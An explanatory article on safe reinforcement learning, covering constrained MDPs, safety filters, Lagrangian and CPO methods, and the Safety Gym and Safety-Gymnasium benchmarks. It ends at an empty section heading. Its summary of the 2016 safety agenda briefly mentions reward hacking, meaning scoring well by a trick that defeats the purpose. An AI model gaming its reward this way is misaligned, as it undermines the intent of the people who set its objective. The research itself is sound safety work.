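# Safe reinforcement learning since 2022: its move into robotics and control, and its bearing on general-purpose AI

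## Safe exploration and what it means for a learner to be safe

Safe reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent can learn by trial and error without doing serious harm. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot's controller, to collect as much reward as possible. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment (for a small robot, perhaps its position, heading and speed), takes an action, such as pushing on a motor, and receives a numerical reward. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose each action. An episode is one run from a starting state to a finish or a time limit, and the return is the total reward for that episode. Over many episodes, the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions with good results more likely.

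The agent does not know beforehand which actions are good, so it has to explore by trying actions that do not look best on its present knowledge. A common method is to choose an action at random a small share of the time. This is harmless in a simulator, where a crashed car can be reset, but a real helicopter that takes a random action near the ground may crash and be destroyed. Ray, Achiam and Amodei observed in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that simulators had made possible most of the field's successes up to then, including superhuman play at Go. Training in simulation and then moving the policy to a real machine avoids some of the danger, but they expected good simulators to be hard to build for settings that involve people or very complex systems.

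### The problem as AI safety researchers stated it

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, brought the term "safe exploration" into AI safety. It described five ways a machine learning system might cause accidents: unsafe exploration, negative side effects, reward hacking (scoring well by a trick that defeats the purpose), oversight that is impractical to apply often, and a change of conditions between training and use. Its running example was an office cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but never try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Such a robot may have exactly the right objective and still cause harm because of what it has not yet learned.

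Engineers often handle this with hand-written rules. They might program a learning helicopter to spin up its propellers and climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, whatever the policy proposes. Amodei and colleagues thought this worked well when only a few things could go wrong and the designers knew them all, but doubted that it would work for an agent running a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation. The alternatives they reviewed included learning from human demonstrations, asking a person to approve risky actions (who may be too slow or face too many requests), and letting the agent explore freely inside a region already known to be safe. They also wanted a set of test environments with varied traps that a clever agent could foresee.

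OpenAI released something close to that in 2019 with Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. After 2022, attention in AI safety turned to language models, and a group at Peking University took over the benchmarks, while robotics and control researchers continued the work. Recently, for example, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues at Caltech trained policies under safety constraints and ran them on a humanoid robot and a small drone (*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

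### Keeping cost apart from reward

Subtracting points for harm is the obvious way to make an agent careful, but it doesn't guarantee safety. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard objection that an agent penalized 100 points for a collision may still choose to collide if it expects to gain more than that elsewhere. Raising the penalty isn't a reliable fix because, as Ray and colleagues point out, a designer can't check before training how safe an agent a given penalty will produce. A penalty that is too small produces an unsafe agent, while one that is too large may prevent the agent from learning anything. Even a penalty that leads to a good final policy doesn't limit the harm the agent does during training.

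The usual remedy is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a formalism that most papers trace to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. Here the environment gives out two numbers at each step, a reward and a separate cost for unsafe behaviour, and the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big]\le d .$$

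Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over all the episodes the policy might produce. A person chooses the limit $d$. There can be several costs, each with its own limit, and many papers give later steps less weight. In the Safety Gym experiments, the cost was 1 for a step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise, an episode lasted 1,000 steps, and $d$ was 25. A policy therefore counted as safe if, on average, no more than 2.5 per cent of its steps involved an unsafe interaction.

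The formula is appealing partly because it is convenient. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) note in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the cost total has the same mathematical structure as the return, so the tools for estimating and improving one also work for the other. Ray and colleagues also had a more principled reason, which is that safety requirements tend to have a point beyond which reducing cost further isn't useful, and a limit, unlike a penalty, expresses this.

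### One episode in fifty

Suppose a robot avoids every hazard in 49 episodes out of 50 but spends all 1,000 steps of the remaining episode inside one. If each step in a hazard has a cost of 1, its average cost per episode is 1,000 divided by 50, or 20, which is within the limit of 25. A robot that touches the edge of a hazard for 20 steps in every episode has the same average cost, so the two are equally safe under the CMDP.

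Most people would want to tell them apart, and researchers have proposed several stricter requirements that do. Wachi and colleagues catalogue seven formulations in all. One still limits the total cost, but in every episode rather than just on average. Another sets a limit at each step. If that limit is zero and must hold with certainty, it forbids any unsafe step. If it only has to hold on average across episodes, it is much weaker than it sounds, because the one-in-fifty robot has an expected cost of 0.02 at every step and so passes a per-step limit of 0.025.

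The remaining definitions need the idea of a failure set, written $\mathcal{F}$: the states that must never be entered, such as a collision. A chance constraint caps the probability that an episode touches this set at any point,

$$\Pr_{\pi}\big[\,s_t\in\mathcal{F}\ \text{for some } t\,\big]\le\delta ,$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $\delta$ might be one in a hundred. The strictest version sets that probability to zero. There is also a measure borrowed from finance, conditional value at risk, which averages the cost over only the worst share of episodes, for instance the worst tenth. If every step in the hazard counts as a failure, the two robots fare as follows.

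| Requirement | Whole episode in the hazard, one time in fifty | 20 steps in the hazard, every episode |
|---|---|---|
| Average total cost at most 25 | 20, passes | 20, passes |
| Total cost at most 25 in every episode | 1,000 in the bad one, fails | 20, passes |
| Average over the worst tenth at most 25 | 200, fails | 20, passes |
| Failure in at most 5% of episodes | 2%, passes | 100%, fails |
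| No failure ever | fails | fails |

These requirements cannot all be ranked in a single order from lax to strict. Expected cost measures how long the agent spends in unsafe states on average, while a chance constraint limits the probability that it enters one at all. The one-in-fifty robot therefore meets the 5 per cent rule, and the one that clips the edge does not. The probability of ever failing is at most the expected number of unsafe steps, so if that number is 0.01, an episode has at most a 1 per cent chance of containing a failure. With a limit of 25, this bound is uninformative because a probability can never exceed 1. A limit of exactly zero makes the probability of failure zero as well, because costs are never negative and any chance of failure would raise the average above zero.

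The example is artificial, but trained policies do show long tails. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, ran five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks with the same limit of 25, and tested each trained policy for 100 episodes. The worst tenth of episodes had costs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Most of these policies also exceeded the limit on average, so the definition does not explain all of the excess. The clearest example is constrained policy optimisation, which on the easiest task had an average cost of 19 and would have passed, even though its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. It also earned a return of only 2.9, while three of the other algorithms earned about 25, so its low average cost did not come from doing the task well. On some simulated running tasks, several methods brought the tail under the limit without giving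 up return, so a long tail is evidently not inevitable.

### Why control engineers reject the average, and where others accept it

If the hazard is a person standing in the road, 49 episodes without harm do not make up for harm in the fiftieth. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, make the control engineer's argument that a system can meet an expected-cost limit and still have rare catastrophic failures. Engineers commonly specify the conditions in which a machine will operate and the failures that must never occur under those conditions, and a bound on an average cannot guarantee that. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that where any cost means catastrophe, no amount of it is acceptable. In their view, a positive limit such as 25 confuses the statement of the problem with a setting of the algorithm. Brunke,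 Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review that tries to reconcile the vocabularies of control and RL, distinguish three levels of safety. They place expected-cost limits in the lowest, where a method only encourages the agent to respect a constraint. At the middle level, constraints hold with a stated probability, and at the highest they always hold.

The objection seems right for collisions, but it doesn't mean that everyone should demand the top level. Stricter constraints usually mean lower reward, as Wachi and colleagues note, and a guarantee is only as reliable as its assumptions about the machine and its surroundings. If a gust of wind can be arbitrarily strong, no designer can guarantee that a drone will never hit the wall, only that the probability is small.

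For some harms, the average is the right thing to control. Wagner and colleagues grant this for wear and tear and resource use, where each instance is minor and the accumulated total matters. If a gripper scuffs its pads a little on every grasp, for example, the owner cares about the replacement bill over a year, not about which day the scuffs happened. Batteries are a popular but more doubtful example. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has an electric car whose total energy use must stay below its charge until it reaches a charging station. That justifies adding up energy use over a journey but not averaging it over journeys, since charge left over from one journey doesn't help a car that runs out on another. One machine can need several of these definitions of safety at once. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes drone networks in which collision limits apply at every state,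 limits on communication delay are statistical, and the battery reserve covers a whole mission.

### Safe while learning, or only afterwards

The definitions so far do not specify when the limits must hold. The 2016 problem concerned harm during learning, but much of the work called safe RL aims only for a final policy that meets the limit. Wachi and colleagues find that algorithms built on totals mostly try to reach the required safety once training has converged, while those built on per-step limits more often try to guarantee it throughout. Wagner and colleagues exclude safe exploration from their scope because they assume that training happens in a simulator or another controlled place. *SB-TRPO* therefore aims for a strict level of safety but does not require it during training.

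*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by contrast, requires every policy the algorithm executes during learning to satisfy the cost limit, but only on average, so a single run may exceed it. Ray and colleagues proposed a looser standard, which measures the cost per step over the whole of training, including early mistakes. They also pointed out that when standard algorithms learn safety from cost signals alone, using only fresh experience and no model of the environment or store of past events, they have to keep running into hazards to learn about them. To avoid these accidents altogether, the agent must start with data, a policy already known to be safe, or some knowledge of how the machine moves.

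### Safe sets and safety filters

Control theory usually begins from that last kind of knowledge. Its basic observation, according to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), is that an action that breaks no rule now can still lead to a state from which disaster is unavoidable. A car travelling at 20 metres per second towards a wall that blocks the whole road needs 40 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared. If the wall is 30 metres away, the car has not hit anything, so it is outside the failure set, but the crash is already certain. At 10 metres per second, the car would need only 10 metres to stop, so the same position would be safe.

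A safe set leaves out such doomed states. It contains only states from which some sequence of actions avoids failure forever while keeping the system inside the set. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives this definition for machines in continuous motion, and control theorists call the property control invariance. One machine can have many safe sets, and the largest is the most useful because it restricts the machine least. Some RL papers instead use "safe set" for everything outside the failure set, which would include the car 30 metres from the wall.

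A safety filter uses a safe set to supervise a policy that may not account for safety itself. Wang and colleagues divide the filter into a monitor, which checks whether a proposed action would keep the system safe, a fallback policy, which can always keep the system inside the set, and a rule for when to intervene. Some filters switch to the fallback at the boundary. Others choose the permitted action closest to the proposed one, which gives smoother motion. In the example, the filter leaves the driver in control while the wall is far away and brakes at the last point where braking can still prevent a crash. If the system starts inside the set and the filter's model is correct, the learner can propose any action without reaching the failure set, even in its first episode. Amodei and colleagues described the same idea in 2016 using a helicopter, which may dive towards the ground as long as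 it can pull out in time.

Finding the safe set is the hard part. According to Wang and colleagues, the best method depends mostly on how many numbers describe the machine's state and whether engineers can write equations for its motion. When the state takes few numbers and the equations are known, numerical methods come close to the largest safe set. For complicated machines, researchers increasingly train neural networks to approximate the set, and the filter's guarantee then depends on the approximation's accuracy.

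## Constrained policy optimisation and the Safety Gym benchmark

An agent can also learn to respect a cost limit by measuring the cost of its behaviour and adjusting, without a safe set or a model of its machine. OpenAI's 2019 post announcing the benchmark, *Safety Gym*, explains the idea with a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. The designer chooses an acceptable collision rate instead of a fixed fine, and the training algorithm raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

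### The Lagrangian method

Write $J_r(\pi)$ for a policy's average return per episode and $J_c(\pi)$ for its average total cost. The Lagrangian method turns the constrained problem into

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \ J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big),$$

where $d$ is the cost limit and the multiplier $\lambda$ is the fine for each unit of cost. To see why this is the same problem, imagine an opponent who looks at the policy and then picks $\lambda$ to make the whole expression as small as possible. Against a policy that exceeds the limit, the opponent can keep raising $\lambda$ and push the expression towards minus infinity. Against a policy within the limit, the opponent can do no better than set $\lambda$ to zero, which leaves the plain return. The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest return among those within the limit.

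No algorithm can solve either half exactly for a neural network, so in practice the policy and the multiplier take turns making small moves. One round of training goes like this:

1. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes, and the algorithm averages their total cost. Ray and colleagues used batches of 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes, for their simpler robots.
2. For each action in the batch, the algorithm estimates two advantages. The reward advantage $A_r$ is how much more reward the action leads to than the policy's average from that state, and the cost advantage $A_c$ is the same comparison for cost.
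3. The algorithm combines them into a score, $(A_r-\lambda A_c)/(1+\lambda)$, and adjusts the policy to make high-scoring actions more likely.
4. It then updates the multiplier by $\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_c-d)\big)$, where $\eta$ is a step size.

Suppose an action has a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 3. When $\lambda$ is 0.5, the penalty is 1.5 and the score is positive, so the agent learns to take the action more often. When $\lambda$ is 1, the penalty is 3 and the score is negative, so the agent learns to avoid it. Dividing the score by $1+\lambda$ never changes its sign. This division appears in the code in *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for SafePO, a library of these algorithms. *CSPO* (2026) explains that it keeps policy updates from growing with the penalty.

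Suppose the cost limit is 25, the batch has an average cost of 60 and the multiplier's step size is 0.01. The multiplier $\lambda$ then rises by 0.01 × (60 − 25) = 0.35. If a later batch averages 15, $\lambda$ falls by 0.10. It cannot fall below zero, because a negative multiplier would reward the agent for causing harm. The multiplier settles only when the average cost equals the limit, or at zero if the agent would stay within the limit without a penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes it as a learned price of violating the constraint.

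Lagrangian methods are appealing largely because they require few changes to an existing training algorithm. That algorithm is usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which discourages large changes to the policy in a single update, and the combination is called PPO-Lagrangian. Researchers later used Lagrange multipliers in the same way to train language models.

Under certain assumptions, this procedure converges to the best policy within the limit, but the proofs require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the agent may therefore go through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect. SafePO's example code starts the multiplier at 0.001, so the penalty for harm is close to zero at first. The *Lagrangian Methods* page for OmniSafe,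 the Peking University library, warns that a large initial value or step size may leave the agent with little reward, while small ones may let violations through.

### Why the fine overshoots

The multiplier is a running total of past excess cost, so it is slow to change direction. Suppose the cost limit is 25 and four successive batches cost 60, 45, 30 and 25. With a step size of 0.01, $\lambda$ rises by 0.35, 0.20, 0.05 and 0, a total of 0.60. It is therefore at its highest when the cost has come back to the limit, and it continues to push the cost down. It starts to fall only once the cost is below the limit, and by the time it is low again the agent has gone back to taking risks.

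Stooke and colleagues recognised this as what engineers call integral control, in which a controller acts on accumulated error. In their experiments, the multiplier trailed the cost by a quarter of a cycle, which is typical of a badly tuned integral controller. Their remedy was the standard one in engineering, a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller:

$$\lambda=\max\big(0,\ K_P\,e+K_I\,I+K_D\,\Delta\big).$$

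Here $e$ is the current excess over the limit, $I$ is the running total of excess and $\Delta$ is the latest rise in cost, counted as zero if the cost fell. Each of the three constants $K$ sets the strength of one term. The proportional term disappears as soon as the cost returns to the limit, which damps the swings. The derivative term raises the penalty while the cost is still climbing. On a task where a four-legged robot presses buttons, the change removed most of the oscillation and greatly reduced violations. However, designers must choose three constants instead of the plain method's one step size.

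### Constrained Policy Optimization and its guarantee

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) had earlier introduced CPO, an algorithm that aims to keep every policy during training within the cost limit, or nearly so. At each update, CPO looks at policies close to the current one and picks the one that it predicts will earn the most reward while keeping the predicted cost within the limit. A policy is close if its action probabilities differ from the current policy's by at most a small amount $\delta$, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence and averaged over the states that the current policy visits. These close policies make up the trust region. CPO does not carry a multiplier over from one update to the next.

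The restriction is necessary because the algorithm only has data from the current policy. To predict a new policy's cost, it takes the states that the old policy visited and estimates how the new choice of actions would change the cost from there. This ignores the fact that a policy with different habits ends up in different states. A robot that learns to move faster, for example, will reach parts of the room for which it has little data. The error grows with the distance between the policies, and Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on the damage:

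$$J_c(\pi_{\text{new}})\ \le\ d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

In this formula, $J_c$ is a discounted cost, in which each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before it. The quantity $\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from choosing the next action by the new policy instead of the old one.

The bound is very loose at common settings. With $\gamma$ at 0.99 and $\delta$ at 0.01, the second term is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon$. If the cost per step is at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so the bound can be informative only if $\epsilon$ is below about 0.07. A single state in which the new policy enters a long stretch of hazard would be enough to push $\epsilon$ above that. Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that would guarantee the limit itself, but its steps would be too small to be practical.

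Even the loose bound assumes that the update problem is solved exactly, which is not feasible for a network with thousands of parameters. CPO therefore approximates reward and cost as linear near the current policy, estimates their slopes from a finite batch, and solves that simpler problem. It then shortens the step until the estimated constraint holds. If an earlier mistake has left no nearby policy within the limit, it takes a step to reduce cost, regardless of reward. Most of the experiments also included a safety margin, which added to the cost a learned model's estimate of the probability that the agent would soon enter an unsafe state.

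In those experiments, simulated robots had to run in a circle wider than the zone they were allowed in, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit, and almost exactly on it for the simplest robot. A Lagrangian method with the same trust region repeatedly over- and under-corrected. Under that method, a four-legged robot on the circle task roughly met its limit until around the 350th update, when it learned how to run and its cost rose faster than the penalty could adjust. Starting the penalty at 1,000 kept the simplest robot safe but could greatly reduce its return. Fixed penalties were no easier to choose, since on the same four-legged task a penalty of 1 led to huge costs, and with a penalty of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

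### What Ray, Achiam and Amodei built

By 2019 researchers were testing such algorithms on different tasks with different measures, which made their results hard to compare. Safety Gym was an attempt to fix this. It has three robots: Point moves on a flat plane with one control for turning and another for driving, Car has two independently driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs and twelve joint controls. Each robot can be given one of three tasks: reach a series of goal positions, press the highlighted button among several, or push a box to a goal. In the standard version the robot also gets small rewards for progress, such as moving closer to the goal. OpenAI has since archived Safety Gym, and the Peking University group has built a successor.

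Five kinds of object can make a task dangerous:

- hazards, which are circles on the floor that the robot can enter but shouldn't
- vases, light blocks that it should not touch or move
- pillars, which are fixed obstacles
- buttons other than the one it is supposed to press
- gremlins, objects that move around and that it has to dodge

Each pairing of robot and task comes at two levels of clutter, which makes 18 constrained environments. Nine more have no dangers, so researchers can check whether an algorithm can learn the task itself. The simulator rearranges the objects at the start of every episode, so a robot can't succeed by memorising a safe route. Ray and colleagues thought this variation important because safety failures often come from conditions that differ from those in training.

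The Safety Gym paper recommended three measures: the final policy's average return, its average cost per episode, and the cost rate, which is the average cost per step over the whole of training. Under its rule for comparing agents, an agent that exceeds the cost limit ranks below every agent that meets it, however much reward it earns. When two agents meet the limit after equal training, one is better if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and does no worse on the other measure.

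### The 2019 results

Ray and colleagues trained five algorithms on all 18 environments with a cost limit of 25, running each algorithm three times per environment from different random starting points. Two of the algorithms ignored cost: PPO and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an older, related algorithm on which CPO builds. The table gives each algorithm's averages as fractions of those for unconstrained PPO. "Violation" is the cost above 25, so a violation of 0.5 means that an algorithm's excess cost was half of PPO's.

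| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

The Lagrangian methods removed almost all of the excess cost but lost most of the return. CPO kept 78 per cent of the return but also 59 per cent of the excess cost, so it ranked clearly below them under the safety-first rule.

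The averages make the best methods look more capable than they were. In the Doggo environments, PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 0.0, so its robot was safe but failed at its tasks. Unconstrained PPO could teach Doggo to walk to its goals, and the Lagrangian methods could teach Point to do its tasks with some regard for safety, but no method taught a legged robot to do its tasks safely. CPO earned a return of 0.552 with Doggo, but its violation of 1.065 was slightly worse than that of ignoring cost. In the more cluttered environments, PPO-Lagrangian's return fell to 0.126.

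### Why CPO lost its lead

OpenAI called it surprising that Lagrangian methods beat CPO, since the 2017 paper had found the opposite. Achiam, one of CPO's inventors, co-wrote both papers. Ray and colleagues attributed CPO's worse performance to approximation errors and inferred that the Safety Gym environments were harder than the earlier ones. This is plausible, because a linear approximation is least reliable where a small change in behaviour has a large effect on cost, as it can in a room full of obstacles. The Lagrangian method depends less on such approximations because it keeps raising the penalty while the cost is too high, whatever the reason.

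But besides changing the test environments, Ray and colleagues left out the learned failure predictor, which in 2017 had almost cancelled CPO's approximation errors. Even without the predictor, CPO had nearly met its limits that year, so the omission probably doesn't explain a violation of 0.593, though no experiment in either paper separates its effect from that of the new environments. Ray and colleagues also tuned each type of algorithm by hand and warned that better settings might exist.

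Later comparisons mostly support the reversal. *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark with its own robots and tasks, ranks Lagrangian methods first on safety and finds that CPO and related methods tend to maintain reward at the expense of safety, particularly in complex tasks. With robot arms, however, the Lagrangian methods struggled to earn reward.

A different exception fits the task-difficulty explanation fairly well. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) included a circle task much like the one from 2017. On that task, CPO had an average cost of 13 against a limit of 25 and a return of 36, while TRPO-Lagrangian had a cost of 75 and a return of 20. On a goal task with scattered hazards, CPO exceeded the limit with a cost of 43 and collected no reward. CPO seems to do best on the kind of task its inventors first tested it on, though these averages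 come from three training runs and are only suggestive.

### What the cost measures miss

A training run can meet the Safety Gym standard with a number of accidents that would be tolerable only in a simulator. The benchmark scores how often an agent has accidents but doesn't require that they stop. Its cost limit is 25 per 1,000-step episode, or 0.025 per step. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps, so a run at exactly that rate would include 250,000 unsafe steps. Doggo trained for 100 million, so its run would include 2.5 million.

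Storing and reusing past experience has not reliably reduced the number of accidents, although Ray and colleagues hoped it would. In Eckel and colleagues' circle task, three methods that reuse experience had cost rates between 0.18 and 0.33, compared with 0.17 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 0.05 for CPO, which do not reuse it.

Ray and colleagues acknowledged that the cost rate also loses information. A run whose cost varies widely can have the same rate as a steady one, and a very long run can dilute very high costs early on. By default, a step also costs 1 whether the robot brushes a vase or drives into a pillar, so the total measures time spent in unsafe contact and only weakly reflects how bad the contact was.

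Eckel and colleagues studied how unsafe steps cluster. They give the example of two paths with similar total costs, one with eight unsafe steps in a row and the other with never more than three. The robot on the first path is wandering inside the forbidden area, while the robot on the second is testing the area's edge and learning where it is. To calculate their proposed measure, expected maximum consecutive cost steps, they divide the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode by the episode's length, take the largest value in each batch, and average over batches. In their experiments they averaged only the worst tenth of batches, separately for each third of training.

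On the hardest of the study's own small tasks, CPO and WCSAC had the same cost rate, 0.11. In the last third of training, though, CPO's longest unsafe runs lasted about 10 consecutive steps of a 50-step episode (20 per cent), while WCSAC's lasted about 25 (50 per cent). If anything, the comparison is unfair to CPO, because each of its batches held ten episodes and WCSAC's held one, and the worst of ten episodes tends to be worse than a single episode. On the circle task, the two measures gave different rankings: a Lagrangian method with stored experience had twice the cost rate of TRPO-Lagrangian but much shorter unsafe runs by the end of training.

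The new measure can also mislead. On three of the four small tasks, TRPO-Lagrangian had the best (lowest) or nearly the best score late in training because it had learned to drive straight through the forbidden area by the shortest route. Its final cost was about 9, above the limit of 5. Eckel and colleagues recommend reading the score together with the cost curve. The measure also suits only harms that worsen with longer exposure, such as those from heat or excessive speed. A collision does its damage in the first step, so a robot that hit a hundred people for one step each would still score very well.

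### Tuning the multiplier since 2025

PPO-Lagrangian is still a standard baseline, and recent work has returned to its multiplier, $\lambda$. In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) compared the automatically adjusted multiplier with the best fixed one. They trained the Point robot on four tasks from Safety Gym's successor, using about 25 fixed values of $\lambda$ per task and ten runs per value. The best value differed between tasks, with no pattern that would help a designer guess it. Higher values gave a lower return, and lower values led the robot to exceed the cost limit. Return and cost also rose almost in proportion, so the robot could not become much safer without a substantial loss of return.

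The automatically adjusted penalty matched the best fixed one on the two simpler tasks and beat it on the other two. According to Spoor and colleagues, this is because an agent with an adjusted penalty first pursues reward and is brought back within the limit later, while an agent with a fixed penalty is careful from the start. This suits someone training in a simulator who only wants the final policy, but it works against safe exploration as Amodei and colleagues defined it in 2016, because the advantage comes from the period in which the agent ignores the danger. Spoor and colleagues conclude that Lagrangian methods should not be considered inherently safe.

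They also tested a controller with the proportional and integral terms. It made the multiplier visibly steadier but did not consistently reduce violations. The share of steps in violation after an agent first reached the limit fell from 44.7 to 17.3 per cent on the circle task and from 20.8 to 2.2 on the pushing task. It rose slightly on the button task, from 24.4 to 26.6, and on the goal task the agent never got down to the limit. They tried only one setting of the constants, so the results show that the controller needs tuning but not how well a tuned one would do. *LOCU* (2026) tried several settings on a problem with more than one constraint and found only a narrow range that kept the costs reasonably steady.

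Others have kept the multiplier but changed how it is set. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists oscillation near the limit and sensitivity to step sizes as known problems of the basic method. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, borrow a different industrial controller, which estimates disturbances and cancels them. They report 74 per cent fewer violations and 67 per cent lower average cost in the best cases. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a network to set a separate multiplier for each state. It also adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation and takes effect before the multiplier has built up. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026)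 adds a similar penalty to a policy that generates actions with a diffusion model, the technique behind many image generators, and reports meeting the limit on every task tested.

A large comparison by Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a benchmark that runs on graphics processors, shows more clearly how the established methods perform. They trained seven safe RL methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, usually ten times each, again with a limit of 25. PPO-Lagrangian met the limit in 23 of the 24 settings, more than any other method, but had the highest return of any safe policy in only two. The PID version met it in 19. P3O, which raises a penalty when the agent exceeds the limit but has no separate multiplier update, had the highest safe return in eight settings but exceeded the limit in seven. The trade-off seen in 2019 between earning a high return and staying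 within the limit therefore remains, though it is milder.

Their repeated runs also help in judging older results. The margin of error on a final score was about 40 per cent of the score with three runs per task, the usual number in 2019, and 22 per cent with five. Many small differences between published methods are therefore probably noise, but the gap between CPO and the Lagrangian methods in Safety Gym, measured across 18 environments, was far too large to be.

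Tomilin and colleagues found the final cost of PPO-Lagrangian and its PID version fairly insensitive to their settings. This is compatible with the complaints about instability, because a multiplier can swing throughout training and still end near the right value, especially in runs of 500 million steps. Return was much more sensitive, mostly to settings unrelated to safety. On the pushing task, reducing how far PPO may move the policy in one update raised PPO-Lagrangian's reward from at most 34 to about 81, enough to overtake a method that had been beating it. Some of the low returns in earlier comparisons, including those from 2019, may therefore reflect poor tuning of ordinary RL settings rather than the effect of the safety constraint.

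## From Safety Gym to Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe

In 2025, Spoor and colleagues tested the Lagrange multiplier on Safety Gym's tasks, using new software in which a group at Peking University had rebuilt them. OpenAI had stopped maintaining the original. A benchmark is useful because everyone runs the same test, so the change of software matters to anyone comparing results from before and after it.

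### Why Safety Gym became hard to run

OpenAI released Safety Gym on 21 November 2019. The README, its code repository's introductory page, now opens with the notice "Archive (code is provided as-is, no updates expected)". The notice is undated, but OpenAI probably added it between the release and 2 April 2023. The notice was there by mid-2024, and as of February 2024 the repository's last recorded change was on 2 April 2023. No evidence links the notice to 2022, when attention in AI safety turned to language models.

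Users had trouble installing Safety Gym almost from the start. It simulates its robots with a physics engine called MuJoCo, which it runs through mujoco-py, a separate OpenAI package for using the engine from Python. Part of mujoco-py has to compile on the user's machine, and this works only with particular versions of the compiler. On OpenAI's *Issues* page for Safety Gym, a user reported a failed mujoco-py build on 25 December 2019, about five weeks after the release. By early 2025 users had filed 20 questions and bug reports, six of them with titles about installation, according to the page *openai/safety-gym issues and pull requests* on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Around the start of 2023 someone submitted a patch to make Safety Gym work with newer versions of mujoco-py and of Gym, OpenAI's standard interface between agents and environments, but two years later no one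 had responded to it.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *Safety-Gymnasium* that updates and support for mujoco-py stopped after 2021. This meant that nobody would fix whatever the next version of Python or the compiler broke, though it didn't cause the trouble. Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *OmniSafe* that OpenAI released its code for training the agents and never updated it, and that the code relied on the first version of the machine learning library TensorFlow, which had been obsolete for years.

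### What the Peking University group kept and changed

Safety-Gymnasium, which the group presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2023, keeps Safety Gym's three robots (Point, Car and Doggo), its three tasks and its main obstacles. The biggest change is that the new software calls MuJoCo directly instead of going through mujoco-py. According to Ji and colleagues, this lets users install the benchmark with a single command and doubles the speed of rendering on a CPU. Safety-Gymnasium also returns the cost as a separate number at every step, while Safety Gym put it in a dictionary of extra information.

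As one of the repairs, Ji and colleagues adjusted the physical parameters of the Point and Car robots, which used to oscillate too much as they moved. The robots are now slightly different, so a score from 2019 isn't directly comparable with one from 2023, even when the task has the same name.

The group also added two robots for the navigation tasks, a racing car and a four-legged "ant". The new circle task closely resembles the one Achiam and colleagues used to test CPO in 2017. In the velocity tasks, simulated bodies such as a humanoid or a hopping leg earn reward for moving fast but must stay within a speed limit. The new suite also improves on Safety Gym's minimal support for learning from camera images, with more realistic scenes and cameras that can supply depth as well as colour.

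In the multi-agent tasks, several agents share one reward but each has its own costs and limits. In some of these tasks, the agents control different parts of a single body, so one agent might control half of the ant's joints and another the other half. In another set, one robotic hand throws a ball and a second hand must catch it and put it down at a target. One version adds a cost of 1 for every step in which a particular forefinger joint bends more than 10 degrees either way, although the joint can physically bend 20. Many copies of these tasks run at once on a graphics processor (GPU).

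Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the suite does not cover constraints involving people working alongside a machine, and that its results may not transfer to real equipment. They leave the move to physical robots for future work.

### Sixteen algorithms on 54 environments

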